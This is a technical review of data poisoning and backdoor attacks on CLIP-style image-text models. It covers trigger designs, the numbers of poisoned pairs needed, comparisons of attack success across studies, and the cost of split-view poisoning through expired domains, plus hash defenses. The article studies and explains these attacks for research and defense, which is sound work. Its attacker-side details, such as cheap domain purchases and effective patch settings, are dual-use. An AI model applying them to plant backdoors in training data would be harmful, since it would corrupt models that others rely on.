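# Evaluating Data Poisoning of CLIP-Style Image-Text Models at Web-Scale Poison Rates

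## What is a CLIP-style model, and what does it mean to poison one?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a method for training a neural network to match images with written descriptions. It trains on images from the web and the text that accompanied them. Nobody has to label the images by hand, so a dataset can contain hundreds of millions of pairs. Training on web data without hand labeling also exposes the method to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training examples to make the finished model misbehave in a chosen way. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to attack CLIP-style models this way, and it showed that a few hundred poisoned pairs among three million could be enough.

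### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP-style model has an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder, which in most poisoning experiments is a convolutional network called ResNet-50, turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The text encoder, a transformer, does the same for a caption. Both embeddings contain the same number of values, and the model scales each to unit norm, so an image and a caption become two points on the same sphere. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the points coincide and 0 when the angle is 90 degrees.

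Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, first tried to make a network predict the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly, and they switched to an easier task: given a batch of N images and their N captions, work out which caption came with which image. Of the N × N possible pairings, N are real. Write $u_j$ for the embedding of image j, $v_j$ for the embedding of its caption, and $s_{jk}$ for the cosine similarity of $u_j$ and $v_k$. The contrastive loss is then

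$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image j among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption j. The loss is symmetric because it weights both directions equally. The temperature τ, which the model learns during training, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

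Take a batch of three pairs, with τ fixed at 0.1 for easy arithmetic. Two pairs are ordinary. The third is a photograph of a parked car that arrived with a caption about a banana, and the similarities early in training might be these:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a ripe banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Photo of a bicycle | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Photo of a parked car | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

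For the car, dividing the similarities by τ gives 0, 2 and 1, and the exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72. The banana caption gets a probability of 2.72/11.11, or 0.24, and the negative logarithm of that, 1.41, is the car's loss term. The dog's and the bicycle's own captions each get a probability of 0.84, so those two images have loss terms of 0.17. The same calculation down the columns gives the captions' loss terms, which are 0.17, 0.41 and 0.55. The loss is the average of all six terms, 0.48, and most of it comes from the car and the banana caption. If training raises the similarity between those two from 0.1 to 0.4 and changes nothing else, the car's term drops from 1.41 to 0.14, the banana caption's drops from 0.55 to 0.04, and the loss falls to 0.18.

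The formula has no term for whether a caption is true. A caption counts as correct because it came with the image, so anyone who supplies image-caption pairs chooses which captions count as correct for those images.

Batch size determines how many wrong captions each right one competes against, and it varies a good deal between studies. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs per batch, Carlini and Terzis used 1,024, and Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) used 128 in *CleanCLIP*, whose defense has become a standard point of comparison.

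### Getting a class out of an embedding

The trained model knows nothing of classes. There are two common ways to make a classifier of it.

In zero-shot classification, the user writes a short description of every class, such as "a photo of a banana", embeds each one with the text encoder, and assigns an image to the class whose description has the embedding closest to the image's. Bare class names work less well, partly because some are ambiguous. ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, includes both construction cranes and the birds called cranes. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy from the template "A photo of a {label}." and another 3.5 from averaging the embeddings of 80 templates. Later work, including most work on poisoning, reused these templates. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without training on any of its labelled images.

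A linear probe classifies images without the text encoder. The user freezes the image encoder, embeds a set of labelled images, and trains a linear classifier on the embeddings. Carlini and Terzis, for instance, used 50,000 random ImageNet training images. Probes need labels but usually score higher than zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, a probe raised the best CLIP model's accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%.

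Radford and colleagues point out that the zero-shot classifier is also linear, with weights that the text encoder generates from the class descriptions. The source of the weights matters for poisoning because a change confined to the text encoder can affect only the zero-shot classifier, while a change in the image encoder can affect both.

### Poisoned pairs, formally

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a clean dataset of image-caption pairs and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of poisoned pairs. The poison count is the number of pairs in $\mathcal{P}$, and the poison rate is that count divided by the size of the whole training set. Both attacks that Carlini and Terzis study start with a target class y′, such as "banana", and a set C(y′) of captions that fit the class.

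In targeted poisoning the attacker also picks one particular image x′ that shows something else, and pairs it with those captions:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(x', c) : c \in C(y')\}$$

The attack succeeds if the finished model's classifier assigns x′ to y′. No other image need be affected.

A backdoor attack uses many images. The attacker adds the same pattern, the trigger, to each and then attaches captions from the caption set:

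$$\mathcal{P} = \{(x_i \oplus \text{trigger},\, c) : x_i \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{subset}},\ c \in C(y')\}$$

Here the attacker wants the model to assign any image with the trigger to the target class, even an image the attacker has never seen, and to still classify images without the trigger correctly.

Papers differ on two details of these definitions. One is whether poisoned pairs are added to the clean data or replace some of it. Carlini and Terzis add them. Bansal and colleagues alter pairs already in the dataset, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, call such replacement standard practice. The choice hardly affects the poison rate (adding 300 pairs to 3 million gives 0.009999%, while replacing 300 gives 0.01%), but an attacker who adds pairs publishes new material, while one who replaces them tampers with existing material.

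Carlini and Terzis mostly find captions for their poisoned pairs by searching the training data for ones that contain the class name. This brings in some odd captions, such as one about a basketball hoop on the side of a rural home for the class "basketball". The alternative is to copy the 80 evaluation templates into the poisoned pairs. This assumes the attacker knows how the victim will later phrase the classes, and it means the test uses the same sentences as the poison. Carlini and Terzis allow this in one version of targeted poisoning but rule it out for their backdoors. Bansal and colleagues use captions of the form "a photo of a banana" even for backdoors.

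### The standard triggers

Nearly all the triggers come from earlier work on ordinary image classifiers.

- Patch, or BadNet: a small square with a fixed pattern covers part of the image. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, started this line of work. On CLIP the usual size is 16 × 16 pixels in an image of 224 × 224, about half a percent of the area.
- Blended overlay: a second picture lies faintly over the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used a Hello Kitty cartoon or a random pattern.
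- Warping, or WaNet: a smooth, fixed distortion bends the image slightly and adds no new content. In a test by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, human inspectors misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, against 8.7% of the patched ones.
- Periodic signal, or SIG: a weak sine wave across the columns of the image produces faint vertical stripes. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add Δ sin(2πjf/m) to every pixel in column j of an image m columns wide, where Δ is the strength and f the number of waves.
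- Photo filter: a preset such as Instagram's "Nashville" recolours the whole image. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, include it in their tests on CLIP.
- Label-consistent: the trigger, usually a patch, goes only onto images whose captions already name the target class, and the captions stay as they were. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, wanted poisoned examples that would not look mislabelled to a human inspector.

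Huang and colleagues give a formula that covers both the patch and the overlay: x′ = m ⊙ Δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x, where Δ is now the trigger pattern, m is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a patch, m is 1 inside the square and 0 outside it. For the overlay of Bansal and colleagues, m is 0.2 everywhere and Δ is random noise. The formula can't describe warping with any fixed Δ, because warping moves the image's existing pixels.

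Papers sometimes use the same name for different attacks. The original WaNet attacker controlled the whole training process and used an extra training mode to make the network respond to one exact distortion; Bansal and colleagues leave that mode out. Barni and colleagues never changed a label, whereas Huang and colleagues treat the stripes as one trigger among several and test unchanged captions separately, with a patch. Turner and colleagues made their poisoned images hard to classify so that the network would rely on the trigger, but the CLIP version in *CleanCLIP* only adds a patch to 1,500 images with "banana" in the caption. The plain patch also varies, from a checkerboard in the upper left corner (Carlini and Terzis) to random pixels in a random place (Bansal and colleagues). When two papers report different results for "BadNet" or "label-consistent", one of the first things to check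 is whether they used the same attack.

Triggers can also be text. In the *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) backdoor attack, adding a phrase to a search query makes the model retrieve images of the class the attacker chose. Experiments on image triggers are far more common, so the rest of the discussion is about image triggers unless stated otherwise.

### Moving an embedding instead of a label

In ordinary supervised learning, an attacker poisons the training data by giving an image the wrong label. That label is one of the classifier's possible outputs, so a network that fits the poisoned example produces the output the attacker wanted.

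CLIP can fit a poisoned pair without giving the attacker what they want. Training can bring the car image and the banana caption together by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's, moving the caption's towards the image's, or doing some of each. All three reduce the loss equally well, but only the first helps an attacker who wants to control how the model classifies images. Carlini and Terzis address this by using many different captions, since moving the image embedding is simpler than moving every caption embedding.

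Bansal and colleagues measured how far a backdoor does move images. They took 500 ImageNet photographs, added a blended trigger to each, and compared the embeddings before and after. In a model trained on clean data the average cosine similarity between the two versions was about 0.8, so the overlay made little difference. In a poisoned model it was about 0.19, and the triggered images sat together in a cluster of their own. (The paper gives these as distances of 0.4 and 1.62, on a scale where distance is 2 minus twice the cosine.)

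Even then, the attacker depends on somebody else's classifier. Carlini and Terzis assume that the adversary can't influence how the model is later used or, if the victim trains a linear probe, access the probe's training data. The embedding of an image with the trigger has to be closer to the victim's description of a banana than to that of any other class on the victim's list. If the victim sorts photographs by dog breed, "banana" is not on the list, so the classifier can't output it, though the trigger may still cause errors.

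### When the poison enters, and who knows what

In pretraining poisoning, the model learns from scratch on a dataset that already contains the poisoned pairs. In fine-tuning poisoning, a clean, already trained model is briefly trained further on a small set that contains poisoned pairs. Bansal and colleagues did both, using 1,500 poisoned pairs each time. They pretrained a model on about 3 million pairs, a poison rate of 0.05%, and fine-tuned OpenAI's released model on 500,000 pairs, a poison rate of 0.3%. Dividing by the 400 million pairs used to train OpenAI's model originally would give a misleading rate of less than 0.0004%, because that training had ended before any poisoned pairs were introduced.

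Pretraining and fine-tuning attackers also differ in what they control. A pretraining attacker normally controls only some of the data. The fine-tuning attacker that Bansal and colleagues consider downloads a public model, poisons it and uploads it again, and so also controls the training. In a third case, a company fine-tunes a clean model on its own data, which has been poisoned. That attacker's abilities are closer to those of a pretraining attacker.

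Huang and colleagues assume a defender who runs the training but does not know the poison rate, the trigger, the target class, or which pairs are poisoned. Most papers on defenses assume something similar but give the defender an extra resource. Chen, Li and colleagues provide image and text encoders already trained elsewhere. The default defense in *CleanCLIP* needs 100,000 pairs known to be clean. Both are reasonable to assume, but they differ, so a ranking of defenses that ignores them compares defenders with different resources.

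### The datasets

| Dataset | Pairs | Poison count at a rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M (Conceptual Captions) | about 3 million | 300 |
| CC12M (Conceptual 12M) | about 12 million | 1,200 |
| YFCC-15M | 15 million | 1,500 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 40,000 |
| LAION-400M | about 400 million | 40,000 |
| LAION-5B | about 5.85 billion | 585,000 |

Radford and colleagues made YFCC-15M by filtering a collection of 100 million photographs, keeping only those with a title or description in natural English. Many of the rest had camera file names for titles. For their own dataset, the researchers searched the web with 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each. OpenAI released model weights but not these pairs, and the non-profit LAION later assembled open collections of similar and larger size.

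Nearly all poisoning experiments use CC3M. Chen, Li and colleagues still ran their main comparison on it in August 2026. Much of the reason is that larger training runs need far more compute. Carlini and Terzis put one training run at roughly 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and 600 on YFCC-15M, while OpenAI's largest vision transformer took 12 days on 256 GPUs, or about 74,000 GPU-hours. CC3M is also shrinking because it consists of links that expire. Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million pairs, so 0.01% of their copy is 230 pairs instead of 300.

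The models typically attacked in this literature are weak even without a trigger because they are trained on so little data. In the zero-shot setting, Bansal and colleagues' models classify about 19% of unmodified ImageNet images correctly, and Huang and colleagues' models about 17%. OpenAI's model with the same type of image encoder, trained on 400 million pairs, reaches 59.6%.

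## How few poisoned pairs are enough, and why so few?

Three poisoned pairs among three million are sometimes enough to make a CLIP-style model misclassify one chosen image. Backdoors take more, but the number varies between studies. In one study, 300 pairs with a patch worked about half the time. In another, which used the same dataset and type of image encoder, 75 pairs worked on 95% of test images.

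### The first results

In Carlini and Terzis's main experiments, targeted attacks on zero-shot classification succeeded 40% of the time with 3 poisoned pairs among CC3M's 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 among YFCC-15M's 15 million. For each setting, they trained 32 models from scratch, each with a ResNet-50 image encoder. In the targeted attacks, they chose a random image from CC3M's validation set and a random ImageNet class, then added as many as 512 poisoned pairs to the training data. The success rate is the share of the 32 models that assigned the image to the chosen class.

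Both cases have a poison rate of 0.0001%. Testing 32 models is too few to tell whether the attack is really less effective on the larger dataset, where it appeared to be half as effective. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 26% to 58% for CC3M and from 9% to 35% for YFCC-15M. The first version of the paper reported a higher success rate, 60% with two pairs, but it counted an attack as successful if the attacker's class was among the model's top five guesses out of 1,000.

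Targeted poisoning rarely fails with a few dozen poisoned pairs. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) trained a model on a million pairs from CC3M and attacked 16 images at once, using 50 poisoned pairs for each. The model classified 15 of the 16 images as the attacker intended. They attacked many images in one model to save computing time, since training 32 models would have taken about 3,200 GPU-hours.

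The backdoor attack needed more poisoned pairs. When Carlini and Terzis poisoned 0.01% of CC3M, or 300 pairs, with a 16 × 16 patch, the model assigned patched images to the attacker's class 50% of the time in zero-shot classification, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. They also tried lower rates, but the paper reports them inconsistently. The text includes 0.0005%, which would be 15 pairs, while the graph starts at 150 pairs, which is 0.005%. The text probably has an extra zero, because the abstract of the first version also equates 150 pairs with 0.005%.

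Later papers often overstate the 0.01% result. Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that an adversary can reach "an almost perfect attack success rate" at that poisoning rate, and they credit Carlini and Terzis with showing that 0.01% is sufficient. Carlini and Terzis's ICLR 2022 abstract says only that poisoning 0.01% of the data "can cause" misclassification, and gives no success rate. The near-perfect figure comes from Huang and colleagues' own experiment, where the patch reached 100% with a ResNet-50. That result also depends on the encoder. For a vision transformer, they report 99.8% for the patch at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which is ten times higher.

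### How large the patch must be, and where it goes

Carlini and Terzis also varied the patch. Producing their backdoor graph had already taken nearly 10,000 GPU-hours, so for these tests they trained eight models per setting and used a measure that needs less compute, a z-score for how much more similar the embeddings of two images with the patch are than those of two without it. A high score means that the patch dominates the embedding, but the score doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds.

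With 75 poisoned pairs, or 0.0025% of the data, a 2 × 2 patch had no effect, but a 4 × 4 patch, which covers only 0.03% of the image, worked. The score rose significantly as the patch grew to 16 × 16, which later studies adopted as the standard size. Larger patches did no better, and the score may have fallen at 32 × 32.

The better placement for the patch depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, a patch always placed in the same corner scored 2.5 if the test images also had it in that corner, and less if they had it elsewhere. Patches in random positions scored almost zero. Above about 300 pairs the order reversed, which surprised the researchers, who had expected a fixed patch to be easier to learn. Extra pairs added little to the fixed patch, while the randomly placed patch became far more effective and worked wherever it appeared in a test image. A likely reason is that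 a fixed patch presents the same pixels in the same place every time, so the network can learn it from a few examples but doesn't learn to recognize it well elsewhere.

This makes one later result hard to explain. Bansal and colleagues put their patches in random positions and poisoned only 75 pairs of CC3M, a combination that had almost no effect on the embeddings in the founding study. Yet their model assigned 95.26% of triggered images to the attacker's class.

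### Why the image moves and the captions mostly stay

Earlier attacks on supervised classifiers typically poisoned about 1% of the training data, a hundred times the rate that Carlini and Terzis needed for their backdoor. Some of that gap comes from dataset size. One percent of CIFAR-10, a common benchmark with 50,000 training images, is 500 images, while 0.01% of CC3M is 300 pairs. Three pairs, however, is very few even as an absolute count.

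Carlini and Terzis attribute the small number to overfitting. Neural networks fit their training examples better than new ones, and the gap is larger for contrastive models than for supervised classifiers. In targeted poisoning, the attacked image is a training example, so the model only has to memorize it with the wrong captions. But the attacker needs the image's embedding to move toward the captions' embeddings, and the loss would be just as low if the captions' embeddings moved toward the image's instead.

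The gradient of the loss shows what pushes on each of them. Let $p_{jk}$ be the probability that the model assigns to caption k for image j. If we ignore the rescaling to unit length, a training step that lowers image j's loss term moves its embedding in the direction

$$v_j - \sum_k p_{jk}\, v_k$$

which is towards its own caption and away from the captions in the batch, each in proportion to its probability. Take the parked car with the banana caption from the earlier example. The probabilities were 0.09 for the dog caption, 0.67 for the bicycle caption and 0.24 for the banana caption, so the direction is

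$$0.76\, v_{\text{banana}} - 0.67\, v_{\text{bicycle}} - 0.09\, v_{\text{dog}}$$

The caption moves by the same rule with images and captions exchanged.

Now suppose the attacker gives the car photograph 50 different banana captions. In each pass through the training data (an epoch), the photograph's embedding is pushed toward the captions 50 times, while each caption's embedding is pushed toward the photograph once. The 50 pushes add up where the captions are alike, which is mostly in being about bananas, and tend to cancel where they differ, such as when one mentions a kitchen and another a market. The photograph's embedding therefore ends up near banana captions in general, probably including the victim's "a photo of a banana".

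Training could also lower the loss by shifting every caption that mentions bananas towards the car, since the text encoder uses the same weights for all captions. The clean data works against this. CC3M has at least 1,500 captions that contain "banana", the number Bansal and colleagues needed for their label-consistent attack, and most of them presumably came with pictures of bananas. Moving the word towards a car would raise the loss on those pairs. No clean pair constrains the car photograph in the same way, because the target image comes from the validation set. Other photographs of cars do constrain it somewhat, since the encoder has to learn to represent this car differently from the rest.

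Carlini and Terzis make only the first part of this argument, that changing one image is simpler than changing many captions, and they don't compare varied captions with repeated ones. Varied captions seem unnecessary, at least for backdoors. Bansal and colleagues used captions of the form "a photo of a banana" throughout and still changed the image encoder. When they trained a linear probe, which bypasses the text encoder, on clean ImageNet data, it assigned 89.81% of triggered images to "banana". The images in a backdoor attack vary, so even if all the captions were identical, the text encoder couldn't move one caption's embedding close to those of 1,500 unrelated images unless the image embeddings moved too.

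### Why a patch is easy to learn

In a backdoor attack, the gradient updates that depend on the rest of the image cancel in the same way. One poisoned pair has a picture of a street and another a wedding, so the updates that depend on streets or weddings have no consistent direction. The patch is the only thing all the images share, so whatever the network learns about it helps with every poisoned pair.

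The patch also appears only with the attacker's captions, whereas a kitchen appears with thousands of different captions and so predicts none of them very well. The patch is easier to recognize than a banana because its pixels are the same every time, while bananas vary in colour, number and position. In a model trained with 0.01% poisoned pairs, Carlini and Terzis found an average cosine similarity of 0.78 between two images with the patch, compared with about 0.1 between two ordinary images.

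That is a very large change for a backdoor that works only half the time. This may be because a model that has learned the patch embeds the triggered images close together, but not necessarily closest to the target class's description among ImageNet's 1,000 class descriptions.

### How quickly it happens

CLIP fits poisoned pairs early in training. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) trained an ordinary CLIP model on data with a poison rate of 0.01% and measured how similar each image was to its own caption after one epoch. The similarities of poisoned and clean pairs overlapped so much that the paper calls the two inseparable. It adds that training on the poisoned pairs once can be enough for an attack to succeed, whereas supervised models need several epochs. The overlap alone doesn't establish that, because it was measured on training pairs and doesn't show how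 the model classifies test images.

"Inseparable" is also a little too strong for 0.01%, judging by measurements the same three authors published a year earlier. Yang and colleagues (2023) poisoned some of a million pairs from CC3M and measured each pair's similarity at epoch 1. They then chose a similarity threshold that would remove 75% of the poisoned pairs and counted how many clean pairs it would also remove. If poisoned and clean pairs were perfectly mixed, it would remove 75% of the clean pairs too.

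| Poison rate | Clean pairs lost when removing 75% of poisoned pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% |

At 0.01%, poisoned images matched their captions somewhat less well than clean images did. At 0.1%, a quarter of the poisoned images matched their captions better than 98.3% of the clean images did.

Yang and colleagues (2023) explain why poisoned pairs lag at first. Clean pairs from one category, such as photographs of dogs with captions about dogs, have similar gradients, which together change the model quickly. A photograph of a dog with a caption about a truck has a gradient unlike those of clean dog pairs or clean truck pairs. Based on the table, at least some poisoned pairs seem to lose this disadvantage when there are enough of them, perhaps because their gradients then reinforce one another too.

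### Same patch, different success rates

Five papers report how well a patch backdoor works in pretraining without any defense. The next table gives their results on CC3M or parts of it. The last column is the number of times the model trained on a poisoned pair, calculated as the poison count times the number of epochs.

| Study | Training pairs | Poison count | Poison rate | Zero-shot ASR | Exposures |
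|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% | 9,000 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 3 million | 75 | 0.0025% | 95.26% | 4,800 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 98.1% | 19,200 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 3 million | 1,500 | 0.05% | 99.94% | 96,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | about 230 | 0.01% | 100% | 6,900 |
| Yang and colleagues (2023) | 1 million | 150 | 0.015% | 78% | 3,600 |
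| Yang and colleagues (2023) | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% | 37.5% or 42.3% | 2,700 |
| Yang and colleagues (2024) | 1 million | 500 | 0.05% | 100% | 24,000 |
| Yang and colleagues (2024) | 3 million | 1,500 | 0.05% | 100% | 72,000 |

(The two figures for 100,000 pairs come from different parts of the same paper and seem to describe the same model.)

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights, and the learning rate sets the size of those changes.

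| Study | Batch size | Epochs | Optimizer | Learning rate | Captions on poisoned pairs | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 1,024 | 30 | SGD with momentum | 0.0002 | Found in the training data | Random |
| Bansal and colleagues | 128 | 64 | AdamW | 0.0005 | Written, "a photo of a banana" | Banana |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,024 | 30 | AdamW | 0.001 | Written from templates | Banana |
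| Yang and colleagues (2023) | 512 (256 for 100,000 pairs) | 24 (30 for 100,000 pairs) | Not stated | Not stated | About the target class, source not stated | Random |
| Yang and colleagues (2024) | 512 | 48 | Not stated | 0.0005 | Found in the training data | Random |

The poison rate predicts success poorly here. The run with the highest rate in the table, 0.09%, had the lowest success, while the run with the lowest rate, 0.0025%, reached 95%. The 0.09% run had only 90 poisoned pairs because its dataset was so small. Yang and colleagues (2024) saw a similar pattern outside CC3M. At a rate of 0.05%, their patch reached only 31% success on MSCOCO, where that rate is 40 pairs out of 80,000 captioned images, and 1.3% on Visual Genome, another small dataset.

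The results don't rank by poison count either, since Bansal and colleagues had far more success with 75 pairs than Carlini and Terzis had with 300. Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues' 75 pairs over 64 epochs make 4,800 exposures, while Carlini and Terzis's 300 pairs over 30 epochs make at most 9,000, because they stopped a run early if its validation performance stopped improving. Carlini and Terzis therefore exposed their models to poisoned pairs up to nearly twice as often but had about half the success. Exposure probably does matter when the rest of the setup stays the same. Yang and colleagues (2023) stopped at 24 epochs partly because further training made the model easier to poison.

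### What could explain the gap

Batch size does not account for all the results. The loss is an average over the batch, so a poisoned pair has a weight of 1/128 in a batch of 128 and 1/1,024 in a batch of 1,024. Dividing exposures by batch size gives 37.5 for the 75-pair attack and 8.8 for the founding study, which puts the two in the right order, but it gives only 6.7 for Huang and colleagues, whose attack reached 100%.

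That makes their experiment the most useful comparison. They used the founding study's batch size and number of epochs, and say they reproduced its results except for clean accuracy. Yet their success rate at 0.01% is twice as high, with about 70 fewer poisoned pairs. Their smaller copy of CC3M probably doesn't explain the difference, since Carlini and Terzis saw little change when they shrank the dataset but kept 300 poisoned pairs. They also changed the optimizer, learning rate, captions and target class, along with details such as a stronger weight decay, which keeps the model's weights small.

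Chance could also play a part. The founding study averaged over many models, while the later figures appear to come from single runs. If a backdoor either works fully or not at all, and half of all runs work, then the three later runs at 0.01% or below would all succeed one time in eight. Those odds are low enough to justify looking for another cause, but they don't rule out chance.

Written captions may partly explain why so few poisoned pairs are enough. They resemble the class descriptions in the zero-shot test, so training on them should bring the triggered images closer to those descriptions. Two results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis compared written captions with captions from the training data and found no statistically significant difference in success, although the results with written captions varied less. Yang and colleagues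 (2024) reached 100% with captions from the training data, though with at least 500 poisoned pairs.

The choice of class may matter as well. Huang and colleagues chose "banana" partly because it is frequent in CC3M. A random ImageNet class may be much rarer, since more than a hundred of the classes are dog breeds, and a model that has hardly seen a class name may embed its description far from the attacker's captions. Yang and colleagues (2024) succeeded with a random class, but they drew only one per attack and may have drawn an easy one.

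That leaves the optimizer and the learning rate, and none of the five papers gives evidence against either. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW also divides by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights that usually receive small gradients still change appreciably. This could help the model learn something as rare as a patch that appears in one batch out of ten. The learning rates of 0.0002 and 0.001 also can't be compared directly, because they multiply different quantities. For an undefended patch backdoor, none of the five papers varies the optimizer, the learning rate, the captions or the target class on its own, so their results can't show which of the four made the difference.

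## Which poison rates are realistic, and which do experiments use?

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculates that an attacker could gain control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, about 40,000, for $60 at 2023 prices. Papers on CLIP backdoors usually quote the same rate. But the $60 buys control of only the images, while most backdoor experiments also change the captions.

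### What an outsider could control

Most large image-text datasets are lists of captions paired with the web addresses of images, which users download themselves. Publishers distribute lists instead of images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The list stays the same after release, but the content at an address can change, so a user may download a different picture from the one the publisher saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

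Their version relies on expired domain names. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can register it and decide what its addresses return. In 2022 the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets to see which had expired, and then checked which of those were for sale. These are their results for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Controllable for $10,000 |
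|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| CC12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

(The shares for $10,000 come from the first version of the paper and those for $1,000 from a later revision with newer prices. All of them are minimums.)

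An attacker who spends ten times as much can buy at most twice the share of a dataset, because they would start with the domains that host the most images per dollar, and those soon run out. The price of a given poison rate also depends little on the size of the dataset. In every dataset studied, control of 0.01% of the images cost less than $60 a year, although that is 330 images in CC3M and 40,000 in LAION-400M. This is probably because larger datasets contain more images from each domain, with an average of 73 in LAION-400M.

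Huang and colleagues cite this work for two other prices, $10 for 0.01% of a dataset and $10,000 for 0.1%. The $10 is a sixth of Carlini and colleagues' stated price, though Huang and colleagues may have read it from the graph of share against budget. The $10,000 fits CC3M in the table from the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper, but it was too little for LAION-400M. At the revised prices, $1,000 was enough for 0.1% of COYO-700M. The revised paper's text still gives the range for a $10,000 budget, although the table beside it uses $1,000.

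Controlling a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, returned an error message to every image request, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, including at least 29 a month of CC3M. They also checked whether somebody might already have tried the attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. They found one in CC3M, which belonged to a domain reseller and returned advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

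All these prices assume a public list, so they don't apply to OpenAI's unreleased CLIP data.

### Images without captions

The buyer of a domain can replace its images but not their captions, which are part of the published list. Someone who wants a model to associate a trigger with bananas therefore needs image addresses whose captions already mention bananas.

CC3M has at least 1,500 "banana" captions, or about one in 2,000. If that count is close to the true number and the captions are spread evenly over the domains, only one or two of the 2,600 images that $1,000 could control would have such a caption. The standard backdoor experiment, with 300 triggered images and 300 new banana captions, therefore models a different attacker, one who publishes images and captions on the web before anyone compiles the dataset. That attacker can write any caption but can't be sure that the compilers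 will collect the pages.

In a dataset of 400 million pairs, the restriction matters less. Carlini and colleagues tested this by training a model on LAION-400M. They altered only their own copies of the images, so nobody else was affected. They chose ten ImageNet classes, each appearing in at least 1,000 captions on cheap expired domains. For each class, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions named the class with one unrelated photograph. In the same way, they paired ten harmless photographs with captions that the dataset's metadata marked as unsafe, to test whether the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP embeddings, would block the photographs.

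All 20 attacks poisoned the same model, a vision transformer, because training it was expensive. The model assigned six of the ten photographs to the attacker's class, and the filter flagged 90% of the harmless ones. Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset (an appendix mistakenly gives 0.000025%). With only ten photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the six-in-ten success rate runs from about 31% to 83%. Still, the experiment shows that targeted poisoning can work at this scale without changing the captions. It did not include a backdoor.

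The caption restriction also makes a 0.01% rate harder to reach in a large dataset. A backdoor at that rate in LAION-400M needs 40,000 images whose captions all name the same class. An attacker could control about 200,000 images for $1,000, so one in five of their captions would have to name that class. The researchers looked for only 1,000 such images per class, and more may have been available for common words. But the realistic poison rate for one class is probably well below the share of the dataset that an attacker could control by spending the same money on domains.

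### Hashes, and what they cost

Carlini and colleagues propose that publishers add a cryptographic hash of every image to the list. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The download program computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if its hash differs from the one on the list.

By the 2024 revision of the paper, six datasets supplied such hashes, including CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. People may not use the check, however. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes, and nearly all the popular download scripts ignored them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

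Users have a good reason to leave the check off. When the researchers downloaded CC3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the copies from 2018. Website owners often resize, crop or re-encode images, and any of these changes the hash. Requiring a match would discard 62% of the available images to exclude an attacker who could control 0.08% of the list for $1,000. A perceptual hash would keep more images because it stays the same when an image changes only slightly. COYO-700M includes one, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

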